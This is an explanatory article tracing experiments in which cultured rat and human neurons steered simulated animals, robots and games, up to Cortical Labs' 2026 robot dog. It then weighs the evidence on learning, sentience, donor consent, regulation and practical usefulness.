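In 2000, the group of Steve Potter, a neuroengineer who later worked at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, connected a culture of rat cortex neurons to an "animat", a simulated animal in a virtual world. *Neurally Controlled Computer-simulated Animals* (DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2000) describes it as the first animat controlled by neurons. The neurons grew on 60 electrodes, the same number that Zhou and colleagues give for the CL1. Software turned patterns of spikes into the animat's movements and, in less than a tenth of a second, sent pulses back to the cells to represent what the animat had sensed.

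DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues wanted to learn how a living network handles information by watching the neurons and the animat's behaviour change together (*The Neurally Controlled Animat*, 2001). The animat moved around a walled space with barriers but had no target to reach, and the group did not find a way to make it improve. Two of this first animat's creators, Wagenaar and Potter, later raised some of the strongest doubts about learning in cultures in the 2006 study they co-wrote, which searched for lasting effects of stimulation and found almost none.

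Physical robots soon followed. In one early experiment, a wheeled robot called Koala approached a second, randomly moving robot and then kept a fixed distance from it. Warwick, Xydas and colleagues point out in *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (2010) that a computer made a yes-or-no decision from the culture's spontaneous activity. Although the Koala's behavior resembles reaching a target, the culture did not control the robot through a feedback loop, and the experimenters reported no learning.

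In July 2003 Georgia Tech announced that a few thousand rat neurons in Atlanta were moving a robotic arm that held three coloured markers over a canvas in Perth, Australia. *MEART* (Bakkum, Gamblen and colleagues, 2007) reports that the arm ran on compressed air and that the cells received pulses as feedback on its behaviour. The software compared the arm's movement with the desired movement and adjusted the training pulses accordingly. A review, *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (2025), reports that the arm could then draw in a desired direction.

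The project later grew into Silent Barrage, an art installation described in *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* (2013). A culture in Atlanta moved 32 robots up and down columns in a gallery, and each robot's height followed the firing rate at two neighbouring electrodes. Coirault reports that the robot dog's neurons were kept a few metres away from it, which was not unusual after these projects.

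Reviewers differ in how they describe another early experiment, which used a simulated aircraft. Yaron and colleagues write that the cultures could learn to keep the aircraft stable. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (2023) says that the experimenters stimulated one electrode for pitch and another for roll, compared the culture's response with an earlier one, and used the difference to correct the flight. If that is accurate, software calculated the corrections, and the culture supplied a response that changed in a useful way.

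### The Reading robot of 2008

The best-documented early robot steered by living brain cells is a small wheeled one at the University of Reading in England, which went on display at London's Science Museum in October 2008. Warwick's team took the neurons from the cortex of rat embryos. The team estimates that there were about 100,000 neurons, though other accounts give 300,000.

The robot drove forward inside an enclosure until its sonar detected a wall about 30 centimetres away. Software then sent a pulse to one electrode under the culture. If a second electrode detected a spike, the robot turned.

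The team had chosen these two electrodes beforehand. It stimulated candidate electrodes one at a time, 16 times each, and looked for a pair in which a pulse at the first brought a spike at the second within a tenth of a second more than 60% of the time. It also ran the robot with a simple electronic circuit in place of the culture:

| | Electronic circuit | Living culture |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses that brought a response (example run) | 100% | 67% |
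| Time from detecting a wall to the response (example run) | 0.075 seconds | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| Turns that followed the detection of a wall (average of all trials) | 95% | 46% |

The averages come from more than 100 trials. More than half of the culture's turns had nothing to do with a wall. They came from spontaneous spikes, which the software also treated as commands. (For the circuit, the example run lists as many spontaneous turns as meaningful ones, which does not fit the 95% average and may be a misprint.)

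The cells did respond to the pulses. In the 140-second example run, the culture made 16 spontaneous turns, or about one every nine seconds. At that rate, a spontaneous spike would fall within a tenth of a second of a given pulse only about 1% of the time, far below the observed 67%. But the 67% is close to the 60% threshold the team had used to choose the electrodes, so the culture had this response before anyone connected it to the robot.

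In a second experiment, the spike rates at two electrodes set the speeds of the two wheels, up to 0.2 metres a second, while the sonar readings set the rate of the pulses. But the pulses came only once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so at full speed the robot could travel half a metre or more between pulses. The sonar's usual range was only a metre.

The team was surprised that the robot seemed to get better at avoiding walls. The researchers suggested that habitual use strengthens pathways, but they had not yet reproduced or measured the improvement.

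### Robots that trained their neurons

Other researchers made training part of the experiment. In *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot*, Novellino and colleagues (2007) describe three five-minute runs in which the robot moved freely, trained, and then moved freely again. During training, each collision triggered a series of pulses at 20 Hz on the side where the robot had hit the obstacle. The team had evidence that such pulses mostly strengthen a culture's response, so the robot would presumably turn away more reliably next time.

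In the 2026 simulation, regular high-frequency pulses came after a success, whereas Novellino's team delivered them after a mistake. It is hard to see how the same kind of pulse could be a reward in one experiment and a punishment in the other. Both methods might still work if the pulses only strengthen certain connections, but then the effect would depend on which electrodes deliver them and when. Novellino's team stimulated the side of the collision, while the simulation software apparently stimulated all the regions at once.

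In *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment*, Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues (2012) connected cultures of cells from the hippocampus of rat embryos to a simulated robot in a circular arena with obstacles of different sizes. The cultures lived on their chips for three to eight weeks. The team reported that the robot performed better with trains of pulses at 20 Hz, but did not know the biological mechanism. A 2015 filmed guide, *Closed-loop Neuro-robotic Experiments to Test Computational Properties of Neuronal Networks*, also reports that closed-loop feedback improved control.

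*Robot-Embodied Neuronal Networks as an Interactive Model of Learning* (Shultz, Lee and colleagues, 2017) probably describes the task closest to the robot dog's. The researchers converted video into stimulation for neurons from mouse cortex and used the cells' activity to move a robot arm. According to the 2025 review, the arm moved towards a target position in the video. Cortical Labs' robot, which uses human cells, came nine years later.

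### Coding, embodiment and training

Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark argued that nobody in this field had yet shown a culture controlling a robot. Bentzen (2016), in *Black boxes on wheels*, identifies three unsolved problems:

- **Coding:** can the experimenters and the cells make sense of each other's signals?
- **Embodiment:** does the culture control the body, or does it merely sit somewhere in the circuit?
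- **Training:** can the experimenters change the culture in a direction they want?

The coding objection starts from experiments in which neuroscientists reconstructed part of what a blowfly saw from the spikes of one neuron in its visual system. Novellino's team used a simplified version of this method in reverse, turning a robot's sensor readings into trains of pulses for a culture. Bentzen replies that a train of pulses can contain information without the cells using it.

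For embodiment, Bentzen tries three definitions of control, each weaker than the last. The first, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a controller can drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants, but nobody knows what a culture wants, if anything. In neuromechanics, the study of how brains and bodies work together, control means that higher brain centres send commands to lower networks, and a flat culture has no such levels. The weakest comes from control theory, the branch of engineering in which a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Even by this standard, Bentzen calls the culture an "unnecessary appendix" whose removal would make the robot work better.

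Reading's own measurements support this, because the robot worked better with the electronic circuit. The culture also did less than a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one. At Reading, the software made the equivalent comparison, checking the distance to the wall against the 30-centimetre limit.

The culture's spikes did make the robot turn, which could be called control, even if poor. Bentzen answers that causing the turns is not enough. The robot's sensors also caused the culture's spikes, so by the same reasoning the robot would control the culture. This answer is convincing for Reading, where the team found a pathway that already worked and decided what its spikes would mean.

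Training is a problem because rewarding a learner requires knowing what it likes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by counting any lasting change in the culture's responses as learning, but Bentzen considers even that doubtful because cultures change so much on their own.

The 2026 simulation study mainly addresses coding. Zhou and colleagues took a practical approach, trying many settings and keeping those that worked rather than trying to discover how neurons represent information. The cultures' responses differed enough between signals to produce some correct steering, so part of the information got through, but the working settings do not explain how the cells represented it.

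Zhou's team also partly addressed one of Bentzen's complaints about embodiment, which is that experimenters choose a culture's outputs to produce the behaviour they want. The team fixed the meaning of each region in advance. Embodiment otherwise remains unsolved, because software still located the food and the agent had no physical body. The team also tried to train the cultures, but had no comparison group of living cultures without feedback.

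### Pong, with living controls

Cortical Labs' older Pong experiment, published in *Neuron* in 2022, did include such groups. The company called the system DishBrain. Other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Cortical Labs writes on its home page that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", but the experimenters gave them a good deal of help.

Human or mouse neurons received pulses whose location and frequency represented the ball's position, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle. Much as in the later simulation, the neurons received regular pulses after a hit and four seconds of noise after a miss. After a miss, the ball restarted in a random direction.

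To test whether this feedback mattered, the team gave living cultures three versions of the game:

| Version | What happened after a miss |
|---|---|
| Full feedback | unpredictable stimulation, then a new start |
| Silent | no stimulation for the same length of time, then a new start |
| No feedback | the ball bounced back and play continued |

In all three, the cells still received signals about the ball. Only the cultures with full feedback made significantly more hits before a miss later in a session than in its first five minutes.

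Drift can't easily explain this result, because the cultures in the other two versions would have drifted too. Repeated exposure to the ball's signals isn't enough to explain it either, because those cultures also received them. DishBrain is therefore better evidence than the later navigation study that feedback can change a culture's behaviour, although the navigation study tested far more settings.

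As further controls, the team ran the game on chips with liquid but no cells, in simulations where random noise moved the paddle, and with living cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball. None of these showed the same improvement.

The cultures did improve, but only slightly, and they still missed often. The silent version suggests that the stimulation after a miss is important, but it doesn't show why.

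### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Doom is much harder than Pong because the player has to move through a three-dimensional building and fight enemies. In the video, the company's Alon Loeffler admits that the cells play like a beginner and often die.

Much more software stood between the game and the cells than in the navigation study. Buntz describes the arrangement from the code that Sean Cole published with the demonstration:

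1. A program on an ordinary computer takes the picture on the screen and the distances to nearby objects and turns them into instructions for stimulation.
2. The CL1 delivers the pulses, counts the resulting spikes and sends the counts back.
3. A decoder turns the counts into actions in the game.
4. PPO, one of the learning methods that Cortical Labs had earlier compared with its Pong cultures, adjusts the software according to the rewards in the game.

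The code includes a comment that the CL1 "performs NO computation". This most likely refers to the program running on the machine rather than to the neurons, as the program only passes on pulses and spike counts. The comment therefore doesn't show how much the neurons contributed.

Cole's test settings can replace the decoder's output with zeros or random values, and Buntz notes that the game still plays. But it may play very badly. Buntz doesn't report how far the score falls without the real spikes, which would be the useful measurement.

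Even a large fall in the score would not prove that the neurons made the decisions. If the software that chooses the pulses also learns, it could work out the best action itself and send the cells a distinctive pattern for it, and the decoder could learn to recognise their response. Removing the cells would then ruin the score because they relayed the signal, even though the software had decided what to do. Experimenters could check for this by freezing both the pulse-choosing software and the decoder, as in the navigation study, and testing whether play still improved.

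Loeffler also says in the video that the team has "solved the interface problem". The team has solved it in the sense that the CL1 can exchange signals with a complicated game, but it hasn't solved Bentzen's coding problem. Less than three months later, Zhou and colleagues still presented the choice of signals as an open question.

### The other robot dog

The robot dog that preceded Cortical Labs' was part of a project on stimulating neurons with light. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* (Molokanova, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes work with human brain organoids grown from induced pluripotent stem cells. The team included researchers from the University of California San Diego and two biotechnology companies.

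Neurons don't normally respond to light. Researchers often make them respond by inserting a gene for a light-sensitive protein, but this can alter how the cells behave. Molokanova's team instead placed the cells against graphene, a form of carbon whose sheets are one atom thick. Light gives electrons in the graphene extra energy, and these electrons push aside positively charged particles in the narrow gap between the graphene and the cell. This changes the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the neuron produces a spike.

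The robot was one of several uses the team demonstrated. Repeated stimulation also helped the neurons and organoids mature, and brief stimulation revealed unusual activity in neurons grown as a model of Alzheimer's disease. The team calls the robot a proof of concept.

According to WATTBA, the organoid received a stimulus when the robot detected an obstacle, and the organoid's response made the robot turn within 50 milliseconds. A robot walking at one metre a second would cover five centimetres in that time. With the best settings in the Honda simulation, a full step took at least six seconds.

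The comparison is slightly unfair, because the tasks were different. To avoid an obstacle, the organoid only had to respond once to a stimulus to trigger the turn. This is much like a reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot pan, and like what the rat neurons did at Reading. In the simulation, the software had to distinguish between three responses and then deliver feedback, which a reflex doesn't need.

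To steer a robot to a target, the cells must keep producing suitable responses until it arrives, because the target's direction changes as the robot moves. This is harder than producing a single response, but it doesn't require the cells to have a goal. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles whose light sensors connect directly to their wheels. If the wires cross, the vehicle heads towards a lamp instead of turning away from it, although nothing in the vehicle represents a lamp or a wish to get there. A robot dog could reach its target in the same way, with three fixed responses, one each for "left", "ahead" and "right".

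An experimenter could test whether a culture learns from feedback or has fixed responses by swapping the left and right signals halfway through a session. A culture with fixed responses would keep turning the wrong way, while one that can learn should eventually correct its turns. Cortical Labs has not reported such a test with its robot.

### What was new in October 2026

Each part of the robot dog demonstration had a precedent:

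| Year | Living cells | What they controlled | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | lamprey brain | small robot | set its path |
| 2000–2001 | rat cortex | simulated animal | move around a walled space |
| 2003 | rat cortex | robotic arm | draw |
| 2008 | rat cortex | wheeled robot | avoid walls |
| 2012 | rat hippocampus | simulated robot | avoid obstacles |
| 2017 | mouse cortex | robotic arm | move towards a target |
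| 2022 | human or mouse neurons | paddle in Pong | hit the ball |
| 2025 | human organoid | robot dog | turn away from an obstacle |
| February 2026 | human neurons and learning software | character in Doom | move and fight |
| October 2026 | human neurons | robot dog | reach a target on a simple map |

Cortical Labs seems to have been the first to use human brain cells to steer a walking robot towards a target. The target is the most important difference from the San Diego robot, which only had to turn away from something. Other earlier robots used rat or mouse neurons, though nobody has shown that human neurons steer a robot better.

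The legs probably made little difference to the neurons. The robot's own controller almost certainly handled the walking, in which case a wheeled robot would have given the neurons the same task. The neurons in a crawler built in 2025 controlled movement more directly, because they drove living muscle instead of sending commands to motors.

The robot dog's predecessor at Reading only had to avoid a wall, but its makers published how they chose the electrodes, what counted as a correct turn and how often the robot made one.

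## Could the cells feel anything, and what is owed to the people they come from?

The cells very probably feel nothing, although nobody has a test that could prove it. It is harder to tell what the donors agreed to, because Cortical Labs doesn't appear to have published the terms on which they gave their cells. The company also doesn't seem to have released an ethics statement for the robot dog, so the evidence on both questions comes from its earlier experiments and from reports on similar tissue.

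### Responding, pursuing a goal and feeling

Reports about cultured neurons often confuse three properties. A system responds to input when a signal changes what it does. It pursues a goal when it adjusts its actions to bring about a particular result. It has experiences when there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person in pain. A doorbell only responds to input. A car's cruise control also pursues a goal, in the modest sense of holding a set speed, but nobody supposes that it has experiences.

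The experiments are clearly relevant to whether the cells respond to signals. In the simulation study with Honda, the best cultures responded differently enough to different signals to steer better than chance. The older Pong experiment gives some evidence about whether the cells pursue goals, because only cultures with full feedback made more hits as a session went on. But the experimenters chose the goal, and the feedback could have changed the cells' connections without the cells aiming at anything.

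None of the experiments measured anything that would indicate experience, and better scores wouldn't indicate it either. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the brain's visual cortex, can respond to objects that they report not seeing, so even in humans a suitable response doesn't guarantee an experience.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The Pong experiment became controversial largely because the paper's title used the word "sentience". *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Under this definition, a system must learn how the outside world affects its internal state and vice versa. It must also infer from its input when to act and what the action will do.

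Neither requirement mentions feeling. In everyday use and in most discussions of animal welfare, "sentient" means able to feel pleasure or pain, so most readers would have taken the title as a much stronger claim than the definition supports. The definition may also cover more than living cells, since a DQN adapts to its input too.

Thirty researchers objected in a letter to *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter and the other 28 signed it. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), they described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" and defended it as legitimate. They challenged the original paper's central claim, that a single layer of neurons can organise its activity to display "intelligent and sentient behavior". According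 to the reply to the letter, they also accused the team of overselling its results and omitting earlier work.

In that reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary". Friston's theory gives ordinary words such as "surprise" and "belief" narrow mathematical meanings, and they had wanted to do the same with "sentience". They had posted a first version of the original paper in 2021 and defined the term clearly after other scientists commented. They conceded that their introduction had left out some earlier studies, and proposed that future papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

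They also cited an analysis in which less than 9% of the response to their work was negative. This is weak evidence, because a count of favourable reactions doesn't show whether specialists accept the terminology.

The reply answers the charge that the team used the word without support, but it is less convincing on why the word belonged in the title, where readers see it without the definition. Cortical Labs' publicity didn't play down the idea either. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a 2021 company post describing its creation as "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind".

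Neither side claimed that the cells had feelings. According to Milford and colleagues, Kagan and three co-authors sharply distinguished consciousness from their narrow sense of sentience in a separate 2022 commentary. The dispute was mainly about whether scientists should use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. Zhou and colleagues call the cultures in the navigation study "third-order" information-processing systems rather than sentient. The term comes from a more recent proposal about agency.

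### A necessary condition for agency

Agency is roughly the capacity to act for oneself, but philosophers disagree about what it requires. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose a condition that they think any agent must meet, whichever definition is right. The team includes the ethicists Lomax Boyd and Julian Savulescu. It also includes the physicist Valentina Baccetti, who worked on the navigation study, and Adeel Razi, a co-author of the Pong paper.

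They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They therefore look at what a system does to the information it receives:

| Class | How the system handles input | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | scales it and adds noise, without memory | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | simple thermostat, reflex |
| II | transforms it by a fixed rule, which can draw on past input | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | ideal memristor |
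| III | transforms it by a rule that changes with the system's own output | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | living neural networks, some AI networks, adaptive memristor |

Here, I is the input, R is the response, ε is random noise and α is the strength of the response. T is the rule that turns input into response, and G determines how T changes. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received.

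Suppose the software repeatedly sends the signal for "left" to a culture that steers the robot. In a Class II culture, the response might depend on the pulses of the last few seconds, but the same recent pulses would always have the same effect. In a Class III culture, each response could change the connections that produce the next one, so the same pulses could later have a different effect.

Kagan and colleagues put living neural networks in Class III on the basis of existing models, without testing a culture. Their own demonstrations are computer simulations of a thermostat and two kinds of memristor, in which the adaptive memristor's response gradually shifted in size and timing. A culture's responses also shift, but some of that change may come from dying cells or fresh medium rather than the culture's own output. An experimenter would have to separate these causes to apply the test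 properly. Class III is still probably right for a culture, since neurons are known for plasticity.

If the proposal is right, only Class III systems can be agents, but a culture could belong to Class III without being an agent. The condition is easy to meet. The adaptive memristor, a single component with two slowly adjusting settings, belongs to the same class as a human brain. A DQN would presumably belong there too while it is learning.

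The team acknowledges this limit but sometimes words its claims more loosely. It calls adaptivity "a minimal expression of agency" and refers to "Class III agency", which could suggest that every culture already has a little agency. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that researchers can't rule this out on these grounds.

The proposal is even less informative about feeling, since its three classes don't measure consciousness. Kagan's team writes that moral status, meaning that an entity matters for its own sake, generally requires consciousness, and that only conscious agency would give a system moral status and rights.

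### Why the cells probably feel nothing

The best argument that these cultures feel nothing is that they lack the brain structures on which experience seems to depend. Many researchers consider the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, essential for consciousness in mammals. Organoids lack those connections, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which reports on a meeting of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates in California. Participants also noted that organoids have no sense organs, means of movement or internal environment to regulate. They thought current organoids were unlikely to be conscious.

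A working group in Britain similarly concluded that organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience, and that they are models of the brain, not actual brains (the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*). Both groups were discussing three-dimensional tissue. The argument is stronger for a flat culture, which has even less of the brain's structure.

The number of neurons matters too, though less than how they are connected. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of a person's neurons but seems to contribute little to conscious experience, so having many neurons is not enough without the right connections. The cultures have neither a large number of neurons nor the right connections.

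Their activity also gives little reason to think they are conscious. Doctors can estimate an unresponsive patient's level of consciousness with the perturbational complexity index. They disturb the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response and measure how well a computer can compress the recording. In a conscious brain, the response is widespread and varied, which makes the recording hard to compress. Milford and colleagues think the Pong cultures, which they put at about a million neurons each, were too small to respond this way. The cultures in the navigation study started with at most a fifth of that number. Flat cultures also tend to produce bursts in which many neurons fire together, and these are widespread but not very varied.

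An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) was similarly restrained about the Pong experiment, describing the cultures' behaviour as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

### The case for precaution

All this evidence relies on comparisons with brains that scientists already believe to be conscious. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference pointed out that theories of consciousness name different necessary conditions, and that nobody has a definitive measurement. Applying the complexity index to a culture would not settle whether it is conscious, because infants score differently from adults and nobody would know what a culture's score meant. In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues, including Razi, who also worked on the Pong experiment, defend a framework for developing validated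 tests of consciousness.

Growing scale is another reason for caution. Some organoids now contain one to two million neurons, roughly as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as possibly sentient. Small size alone is therefore a poor guarantee that an organoid feels nothing. But a bee's neurons have an organisation that no culture has, so the comparison doesn't show that such an organoid feels anything. When machines are linked, as in Cortical Labs' HIVE, it is also unclear whether to judge the fifteen cultures separately or as one larger system.

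Milford and colleagues base the most pointed argument for precaution on the Pong team's own theory. The neuroscientist Mark Solms, partly in work with Friston, has extended that theory, the free energy principle, into an account of consciousness in which an organism feels rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. If Solms is right and a culture were complex enough to be conscious, the noise that followed each miss in Pong would be unpleasant by design.

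Milford's team then applies four conditions for suffering from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a model of itself, so that an experience can be its own.
- Something can frustrate its preferences, which produces a negative state.
- It can't distance itself from that state.

The team finds no clear evidence that the Pong cultures met these conditions, but thinks a more complex successor might. Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on research that could create artificial suffering. Milford and colleagues think a ban on all related research may be excessive. They recommend strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses of such systems and the length of experiments until researchers agree on how to measure consciousness.

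This argument has two weak points. First, someone can accept the free energy principle as an account of learning without accepting Solms's theory of feeling. Second, in that theory, pleasure and displeasure help an organism keep its body within the limits it needs to survive, but random pulses at a harmless current don't threaten a culture's survival, and the CL1 or laboratory staff regulate its temperature and nutrients whatever it does.

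Even so, a precaution could be easy. If cultures learned equally well with a regular pattern in place of the noise, experimenters could stop using noise, the only signal that anyone has a specific reason to worry about.

The neurons' human origin matters less in an argument about suffering. Milford and colleagues mention it because Britain's Warnock Committee, whose work led to the 14-day limit on embryo research, considered human origin alongside the potential to feel pain and to become an individual person. But a human neuron in a dish is not obviously more likely to contribute to a feeling than a rat neuron in the same arrangement, so the human origin matters mainly because a person supplied the cells.

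### Does a robot body change anything?

Connecting a culture to a robot slightly weakens one argument that the cells feel nothing. Some ethicists had treated organoids as a lesser moral concern because they had no inputs or outputs, and the participants at Asilomar counted the lack of senses and movement as evidence against consciousness. A culture that steers a robot has simple forms of sensing and movement.

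However, the Pong and grid-world cultures already had inputs and outputs. If the robot's software used a similar scheme, a simulation could have sent its neurons the same pulses, and nothing in the dish would have been different. The cells would have received no signals about the robot's battery level, joint strain or leg damage unless the experimenters added them.

Kagan and colleagues similarly argue that a person's capacity for agency doesn't shrink when their body can't carry out an intended action. By the same reasoning, adding legs to a culture doesn't increase its capacity for agency. A robot would matter more if it sent the cells continuous, detailed information about its own condition, and if the cells' survival depended on how they responded. That would come closer to the internal regulation that current cultures lack.

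The robot body may affect the audience more than it affects the cells. People readily see intentions in a machine that walks like a dog towards a target, but would be less likely to see them in a dot moving across a grid.

### Who were the donors?

Zhou and colleagues grew the neurons for the navigation study from two stem-cell lines, CLV3.1 and CLV4.4. They don't state who donated the original cells, when, or what the donors agreed to. The robot's neurons may have come from the same lines, but Cortical Labs has not confirmed this. The University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing* describes the CL1's stem cells as "donated by volunteers". This is consistent with Kagan's account that the donors were consenting adults, but it doesn't specify the terms of the donation.

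The human astrocytes in some of the cultures came from other people, and the study gives no details of those donors either.

The Pong paper offered slightly more. Milford and colleagues write that its ethics statement named the Australian *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* and a code for animal research, and reported that the institutions involved had given approval. They found it "surprisingly short" on the ethical issues.

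A committee's approval of the research doesn't show that donors expected their cells to end up in a computer that customers can rent. Stem-cell donors often give generic consent, which permits a broad range of research without naming each project. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that researchers can store stem cells for so long that nobody could have foreseen the later uses at the time of donation. Its working group accepts generic consent as common practice but wants donors to have enough information to make a real choice.

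The donors' consent may also not cover commercial computing. The Australian statement has long distinguished between three kinds of consent to research, covering one project, related research, or any future research. A university that rents a CL1 to study learning is doing research, even if Cortical Labs makes a profit, but a customer who rents one to run a game or control a machine may not be. Whether the donors agreed to such uses depends on the wording of the consent form, so publishing it would help.

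Stem-cell banks already publish much of this information, and a public registry, hPSCreg, collects it for individual lines. Its entry for a Canadian line, *CBIGi001 B*, records that an ethics board approved the consent arrangements and that the donor will not benefit financially. It also lists use by for-profit corporations as permitted. An equivalent record for CLV3.1 and CLV4.4 would clear up several basic questions, though permission for commercial use would not show that donors had heard of living computers.

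At a minimum, donors have a strong claim to know that their cells may become working neural tissue, that a company may sell access to it, and that others may connect it to machines. Some people who would donate cells for dementia research might object to their cells steering a robot. They should be able to refuse before the laboratory creates a cell line, because one donation can supply neurons indefinitely and it would be hard to recall cells from frozen stocks and working machines.

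### Which rules apply?

Current rules mostly govern how researchers obtain cells, not what the cells later become. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that laboratories make from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that this excludes organoids, and the same wording would exclude flat cultures. Separate rules cover collecting and storing stem cells.

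The Council's working group considers new legislation premature while organoids show no sign of sentience. It prefers guidance and regular monitoring, and wants the government to prepare options in case the science changes.

The main international reference is the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. They sort projects by the level of review required, from simple reporting to specialised oversight, and prohibit some outright. Ordinary stem-cell cultures and most organoids that stay in a dish fall into the lightest category. The guidelines place few special demands on either, so they don't treat a flat culture much more leniently than an organoid. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference, the society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in 18 years, and some participants doubted that questions such as sentience fall within its expertise.

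In the United States, university committees review consent, animal welfare and, at some institutions, stem-cell research. They examine the proposals researchers submit and have little means of following a whole field. In *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, Cortical Labs announced a framework for responsible use that it has worked on with outside ethicists. Such a framework can guide the company but does not replace independent oversight.

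The newest proposals focus on organoids, which could leave out flat cultures like the ones that played Pong and navigated the grid. The Nuffield working group defines organoids as three-dimensional tissue that organises itself. Treating the two differently is defensible for now, since organoids resemble brains more closely. But the Asilomar participants also discussed triggers for mandatory ethical review based on size, complexity and function, which could apply to a flat culture if it grew large enough or began to do things that current cultures can't.

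## What would have to improve before such a robot is useful?

The cells would have to do something that a robot's ordinary software can't, and no published test shows this yet. Robots without living cells already find their way through places far more complicated than a simple map. Cortical Labs expects cells to adapt better when conditions change, but nothing in the reports suggests that the robot dog had to do so. Cultures are also slow, take in very little information, vary from day to day and die within months. The company's answer to the variation is HIVE, its system of linked machines.

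### What would the cells be for?

Kagan argues, according to Nield, that robots move well but still struggle to decide where and when to act. In the long term, Kagan aims to support robots that make decisions in unpredictable surroundings. Nield suggests uses in remote or hazardous places, and in assistants that learn a person's habits over time. In a statement quoted by Nexithon Technologies, Chong similarly presents biological computing as a supplement to AI where data is sparse.

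Navigation is a weak argument for using cells, because conventional robots already do it well. A typical robot uses laser or camera measurements to build a map while working out its own position on it. A planning program then finds the best route and looks for another if something blocks the way. Many robot vacuum cleaners work like this. In September 2021, teams in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the American military's research agency, sent robots into an unfamiliar underground course. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks and report their positions, with one human supervisor per team. The winning team, CERBERUS, relied mainly on four-legged robots. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so any new navigation method in late 2026 has a high standard to meet.

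Kagan has a better case on adaptation. Driverless taxis have stopped in the middle of fire scenes and blocked roads because their developers hadn't prepared them for such situations. A controller that could learn on the spot from a few mistakes would be valuable. The cultures' best published result, needing fewer moves than a DQN to reach the same score, is some evidence that they could learn this way.

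The simulated task stayed the same throughout, and software controlled when the cells acted. At every step it required one of three moves, and none of them was to wait. A relevant test would change something without warning, such as by making every left turn twice as wide. The experimenters would then count how many moves the cells and a learning program each needed to recover.

### Slow decisions and a narrow channel

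With the best settings in the simulation, a culture took two to four seconds to choose a move. A robot walking at one metre a second would cover two to four metres in that time. It could stop and wait, which might be acceptable for inspecting pipes but not for crossing a road. Leaving out the feedback after training would make each step three times as fast, but this would help only if the culture kept its skill without the feedback.

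The amount of information is a harder limit. A sensor with three possible readings can deliver at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per step, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A small camera picture contains many thousands of bits. Software could first reduce the picture to three readings, but then the software would be doing most of the interpreting.

Schottlender and colleagues gave a culture a richer signal in their July 2026 study, the fullest published test of a rented CL1 by an outside group. They shrank each picture of a handwritten digit from 28 by 28 pixels to four by four, so that each of the 16 pixels had its own electrode. They report that accuracy fell from 95.6% with two digits to 50.6% with four, where guessing would give 25%.

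The fall is worse than it looks. If all digits were equally common and the errors were evenly spread, the information that got through per image was

log₂ M + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / (M − 1))

where M is the number of digits and a is the accuracy. This gives about 0.74 bits for two digits but only 0.22 bits for four. With more to distinguish, the system therefore transmitted less in total. An uneven pattern of errors would change the second figure. If the culture had separated two pairs of digits perfectly but confused the digits within each pair, for instance, 50% accuracy would correspond to a full bit.

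The sessions were also slow, taking about 11 seconds per image. Ordinary software can easily tell a 0 from a 1, even in an image of only 16 squares, because a 0 usually covers much more of the picture. The result is useful for measuring the channel into and out of the cells, as the team intended, but the culture offered no practical advantage.

### Sixty electrodes, and which ones to use

A CL1 has about 60 electrodes. If they were divided evenly among the simulation's input region and its three move regions, each region would have at most 15. A robot with ten commands would need eleven regions with only five or six electrodes each, so a few badly placed cells could spoil a command.

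Denser chips exist. The chip in the 2022 Pong experiment had about 26,000 electrodes, roughly a thousand of which could record at once. But the cultures improved only slightly at Pong, so adding electrodes may not help much until researchers know more about which signals to send through them.

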